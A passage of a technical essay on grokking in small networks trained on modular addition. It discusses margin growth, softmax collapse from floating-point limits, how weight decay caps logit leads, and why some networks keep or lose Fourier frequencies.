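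Lyu and Li saw this slow progress in networks that classify handwritten digits. After 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The doubling learning rate of Morwani and colleagues served the same purpose.

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a ReLU network with one-hot inputs on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. They used no weight decay and set the learning rate inversely proportional to the loss, which allowed much longer total training times than a constant learning rate could reach. Test accuracy rose from near zero to 100% as the total training time went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

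### Where computer arithmetic stops the growth

Rounding errors can end training much earlier. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most training uses, adding a number below 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001) to 1 gives exactly 1. Cross-entropy sums exponentials over all the candidate answers. Once every wrong logit is about 16 below the correct one, rounding removes the wrong answers from this sum, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct logit are both exactly zero.

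Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition mod 113 without weight decay. With enough training pairs, the networks began to generalize, then stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse came later with 64-bit arithmetic, where the limit is a lead of about 36. With 40% of the addition table, it came before test accuracy improved at all.

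Wrong logits still receive small gradients after the collapse, so the weights do not freeze completely. Prieto and colleagues set the gradient for the correct logit to zero to test whether its absence was enough to explain the result, and generalization stopped in much the same way.

They also replaced the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. The networks then generalized from 40% of the table without decay, even though their weight norms increased. This shows that floating-point arithmetic had been the obstacle. However, the new loss falls only as a power of the logits, so theorems that assume an exponential tail do not apply to it.

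Prieto and colleagues traced the large logits to the direction of the gradient. After a network fits its training pairs, gradient updates mostly scale up the weights without changing their proportions. In a homogeneous network, this scaling lowers the loss but leaves the normalized margin unchanged. When they removed the part of the gradient that scales the weights, the networks generalized without the long delay.

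### How large the lead becomes with weight decay

With weight decay, the leads stop growing once larger weights would add as much to the penalty as the larger logits they produce would take off the loss. We can calculate where this happens, but the calculation and the comparisons of frequencies that follow are not published results.

Suppose that training minimizes the average cross-entropy plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², and that n wrong answers all trail by the same lead q on every input. If the loss is small, it is approximately n e^(−q). Increasing all the weights by a small fraction ε raises q by νεq. The loss falls by νq n e^(−q) ε and the penalty rises by λ‖θ‖² ε. At the minimum these are equal, which gives

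q = log(1/λ) + log(νqn/‖θ‖²).

For λ = 10⁻⁴, the first term is 9.2. The second term depends on the network but changes slowly with λ. It is about −1 for the one-hot squared network with all 56 frequencies at p = 113 and six neurons per frequency, so the lead settles near 8.2. Reducing λ by a factor of ten adds only about 2.4 to the lead. Networks therefore approach the limit of Wei and colleagues, in which λ goes to zero, as slowly as they approach the limit of infinite training time.

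The formula does not apply to AdamW, because its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a decay of 1, for which log(1/λ) is zero, yet their main transformer's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ implies an average margin of at least 15 across the table. McCracken and colleagues used Adam with an L2 penalty, which satisfies the formula if training converges.

### What a finite lead means for the frequencies

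We found earlier that, under the L2 norm, a squared network with all 56 frequencies at equal strength cannot raise its margin by small steps. At realistic leads, though, such steps can lower its loss.

To see this, we shift a little strength between the frequencies and then rescale the weights to restore the L2 norm. Let ε_k be the relative change in the strength of frequency k before rescaling, with the total strength unchanged. To second order, the logarithm of the loss changes by

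(q/(p−1)) · (q/p − 1/3) · Σ ε_k².

The q/p term appears because the correct answer's leads over different wrong answers are no longer equal, which raises the loss. The 1/3 term appears because the penalty on strength x is proportional to x^(2/3) at degree 3, so uneven strengths need a smaller norm than equal strengths with the same total. Rescaling to the original norm then makes all the logits larger.

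These shifts therefore lower the loss whenever q is less than p/3, which is about 38 for p = 113. With λ = 10⁻⁴ the lead is 8.2, so the uniform network is not a local optimum of the penalized loss. The network would be stable against these shifts only if λ were below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Removing a whole frequency also lowers the loss at the same L2 norm. At a lead of 8.2, the network with 55 frequencies has about 7% less loss than the full network. The advantage disappears only at a lead of about 150.

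| Lead at p = 113 | What happens at this lead |
|---|---|
| 8 | An L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴ stops further growth |
| 16 | 32-bit arithmetic loses the wrong answers |
| 36 | 64-bit arithmetic loses the wrong answers |
| 38 | Equal strengths become stable against small shifts under the L2 norm |
| 150 | Removing one frequency no longer lowers the loss at a fixed L2 norm |

The comparison also applies to gradient flow without decay, which turns the weights toward directions with a lower loss at the same norm. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would fail just before the uniform squared network became stable.

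The term 1/3 is absent under the theorem's L2,3 norm, because moving strength between frequencies does not change the norm. The same is true of the L2 norm for one-hot ReLU networks if their neurons are pure waves. The full set of frequencies then remains the best choice at any lead.

But even there, the last few frequencies help only slightly. At a lead of 8.2, dropping one of 56 frequencies raises the loss by only about 0.6%, which a 0.07% increase in total strength offsets. A one-hot ReLU network probably keeps all its frequencies more because nothing removes them than because each one lowers the loss much.

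### Training on part of the table

With fewer training pairs, the margin has fewer constraints and memorization needs fewer neurons. The lookup table of Morwani and colleagues needs two neurons per training pair. If the training set contains a fraction f of the addition table, the lookup table's L2,3 margin at p = 113 is 0.13/f times that of the full Fourier network. At 30% of the addition table, this ratio is 0.44. That is close to the 0.48 for the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' main run, and above the values for their other four sets of key frequencies.

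With 30% of the pairs in the training set, the lookup table's relative margin under the L2 norm is about 0.11, compared with 1.6 for the five-frequency network. A preference for a large margin therefore favors the Fourier solution much more clearly with ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the L2 norm, than with the theorem's L2,3 norm. With fewer than about 13% of the pairs in the training set, the lookup table would have a larger L2,3 margin than the network with every frequency.

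*Why Do You Grok?* proves two results about how much data a network needs. The first concerns the kernel regime, where the learning rule treats all residues as interchangeable symbols, so learning the addition table is as hard as learning any table made by shuffling its rows, columns and answers. Such a learner needs a constant fraction of the p² pairs. With less data, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. This does not prove that its accuracy is low, because a network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first.

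The second result concerns squared networks whose width is at least 8p and grows in proportion to p. If such a network fits its training pairs with an L∞ margin within a constant factor of the largest possible, its test error is small once the number of training pairs is well above p^(5/3), up to logarithmic factors. This threshold is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table, which shrinks as p grows. For p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640 pairs, or 21% of the table, but the bound omits constants that could change this number considerably.

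This result concerns only the L∞ norm and does not establish the same data requirement for the L2 or L2,3 norm.

The training split is probably not the main reason for missing frequencies, because McCracken and colleagues trained their networks on the same 90% of the table, and whether the networks kept or lost frequencies depended on the architecture. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained one-hot ReLU networks on 80% of the table at p = 31 and report that every frequency carried information about the held-out answers.

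### The late switch toward a large margin

Lyu and colleagues prove when a network leaves the kernel regime if it starts from large weights. They multiply some fixed initial weights by a large factor α and train with a small weight decay λ. At first the network can fit its training data with only a slight change in the direction of its weights. Decay meanwhile shrinks the weights in proportion to α e^(−λt), which reaches ordinary size at time

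t = (1/λ) log α.

Until shortly before this time, the network behaves like the maximum-margin classifier for its initial, fixed features. At some point shortly afterward, its weights point in nearly the same direction as a KKT point of the L2 margin problem. The gap between the two times is small compared with (1/λ) log α, which explains why test accuracy can jump suddenly after a long delay.

The theorem assumes gradient flow, two classes, an exponential loss, a smooth homogeneous network whose initial output is zero, and initial features that can separate the training data. The margin problem includes only the training pairs, so a KKT point can still give wrong answers on other pairs. In linear classification with data that suited the initial features, Lyu and colleagues saw test accuracy fall from 100% to nearly 50% after the switch.

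In the modular addition experiments, the effects went in the predicted direction. The one-hot ReLU network at p = 97 fitted its training pairs within 10⁶ steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% at around 10⁷ steps. Larger initial weights delayed the jump. Stronger weight decay made it happen earlier, except when the decay was too strong for the network to fit the training data.

With a learning rate η, decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink a weight by a factor of e if nothing else is changing it. In this experiment, that period is five million steps, so the jump came after about two periods. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the period was 1,000 steps and training lasted 40 periods. That gave decay plenty of time to remove unused waves, so too little training cannot explain why their transformers used few frequencies.

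### How features change after the network fits its training data

He and colleagues followed grokking in a ReLU network at p = 23, with 75% of the table and a weight decay of 2. They divide training into three stages:

- The network memorizes its training pairs. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different rates, so the neurons are mixtures of waves.
- Decay removes the weaker frequencies in each neuron while the strongest one continues to grow. The total weight norm still increases, and the test loss drops sharply.
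- From about step 10,000, decay is the dominant force. It slowly cleans up the remaining weights, and test accuracy approaches 100%.

The network memorizes the training set in two stages. Because both inputs share the same weights, it gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a). It first learns the pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, while its accuracy on training pairs that appear in only one order falls to zero. It then learns those pairs too. By step 1,000, it fits the whole training set and correctly answers the test pairs whose reverse is in the training set, but not the other test pairs.

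The second stage removes frequencies from individual neurons, but not necessarily from the network. If one neuron loses frequency 3 and keeps frequency 5 while another does the opposite, the network still has both. He and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's spectrum was, which can increase while the number of frequencies in the network stays the same.

In transformers, the parts that perform modular addition can also form before test accuracy suddenly improves, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which summarizes results from Nanda and colleagues. Test accuracy rises during a later cleanup, when interference from memorization fades.

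Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that features can keep changing while the training loss barely changes. They trained 20 one-hot ReLU networks with 512 neurons at p = 31. Each layer's updates had a fixed length, so they stayed the same size even when the gradient was small. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its cross-entropy stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

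The Fourier fraction is the share of variation in the hidden features that depends only on (a+b) mod p, after subtracting each neuron's average activation. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during the flat period and hardly changed afterward, up to update 40,000. Most of the increase came from a decline in other variation. The total variation fell to about a fifth of its initial value, while the part that depends on the sum grew by only 22% to 31%.

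A loss of 1.5 is far from the limit in the margin theorems, since it corresponds to a probability of only about 22% for the correct answer. The features can become more useful long before the smallest lead dominates the loss.

### Why 0.12 is not far from 2/5

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give a Fourier fraction of 2/5 for the maximum-margin network with squared activation. Squaring the sum of equal waves in a and b produces waves in a+b and a−b with amplitude 1, and waves in 2a and 2b with amplitude 1/2. Their energies are in the ratio 4:4:1:1, so the wave in a+b has 4/10, or 2/5, of the total energy.

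The activation function changes the fraction even when the input weights are perfect waves, so a fraction below a third does not mean that their ReLU networks had gone less than a third of the way toward the maximum-margin solution. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is a wave in a plus a wave in b, neither of which depends only on the sum, and it accounts for about 74% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

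For a ReLU neuron with equal pure waves in u and v, and large p, the fraction works out as

(4/π²)(1/2 − 4/π²) / (1/2 − 16/π⁴) ≈ 0.114.

We calculated this value, which is very close to the measured values of 0.115 to 0.120. The ReLU networks may therefore have been near the end of the change that the fraction can detect. The match does not prove that their neurons were pure waves, because other weights can give the same fraction. The fraction also does not show how many frequencies a network uses, because if all the neurons are pure waves, it is the same for one frequency as for all 15.

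### Whether longer training adds or removes frequencies

At degree 3, longer training is unlikely to add frequencies to a network that already uses only a few. A missing frequency's amplitude has to be fairly large before it grows relative to the others, and weight decay shrinks it in the meantime. Over 40 decay periods, the amplitude of a frequency that the gradient does not reinforce shrinks by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. Under AdamW, small noisy gradients can keep the amplitude from becoming that small, but they do not make it grow in a consistent direction.

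Longer training may remove some frequencies. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained one-block transformers at p = 113 on 20% of the addition table. When these reached 50% held-out accuracy, the vector from which they computed the logits contained between 7 and 13 of the 56 frequencies. The fully trained transformers of Nanda and colleagues had three to five key frequencies at the same p. The difference is consistent with some frequencies disappearing late in training, but the two groups also used different optimizers, amounts of data and ways of counting frequencies.

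The dropout runs of Nanda and colleagues are consistent with this, since they had more key frequencies and may have been trained too little. But Ding and colleagues sometimes saw a frequency grow back after it had been removed.

The calculations give no reason to expect whole frequencies to disappear with more training in one-hot ReLU networks. At degree 2, a missing frequency could even grow back from a small size. But at ordinary decay strengths the loss favors its return only weakly, so regrowth could take a long time.

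A direct test would follow individual embedding networks and one-hot ReLU networks for many decay periods after they generalize. At regular checkpoints, the test would delete each frequency in turn to see whether the loss rises. The networks with an embedding should lose frequencies or keep the same few, while the one-hot ReLU networks should keep them all.
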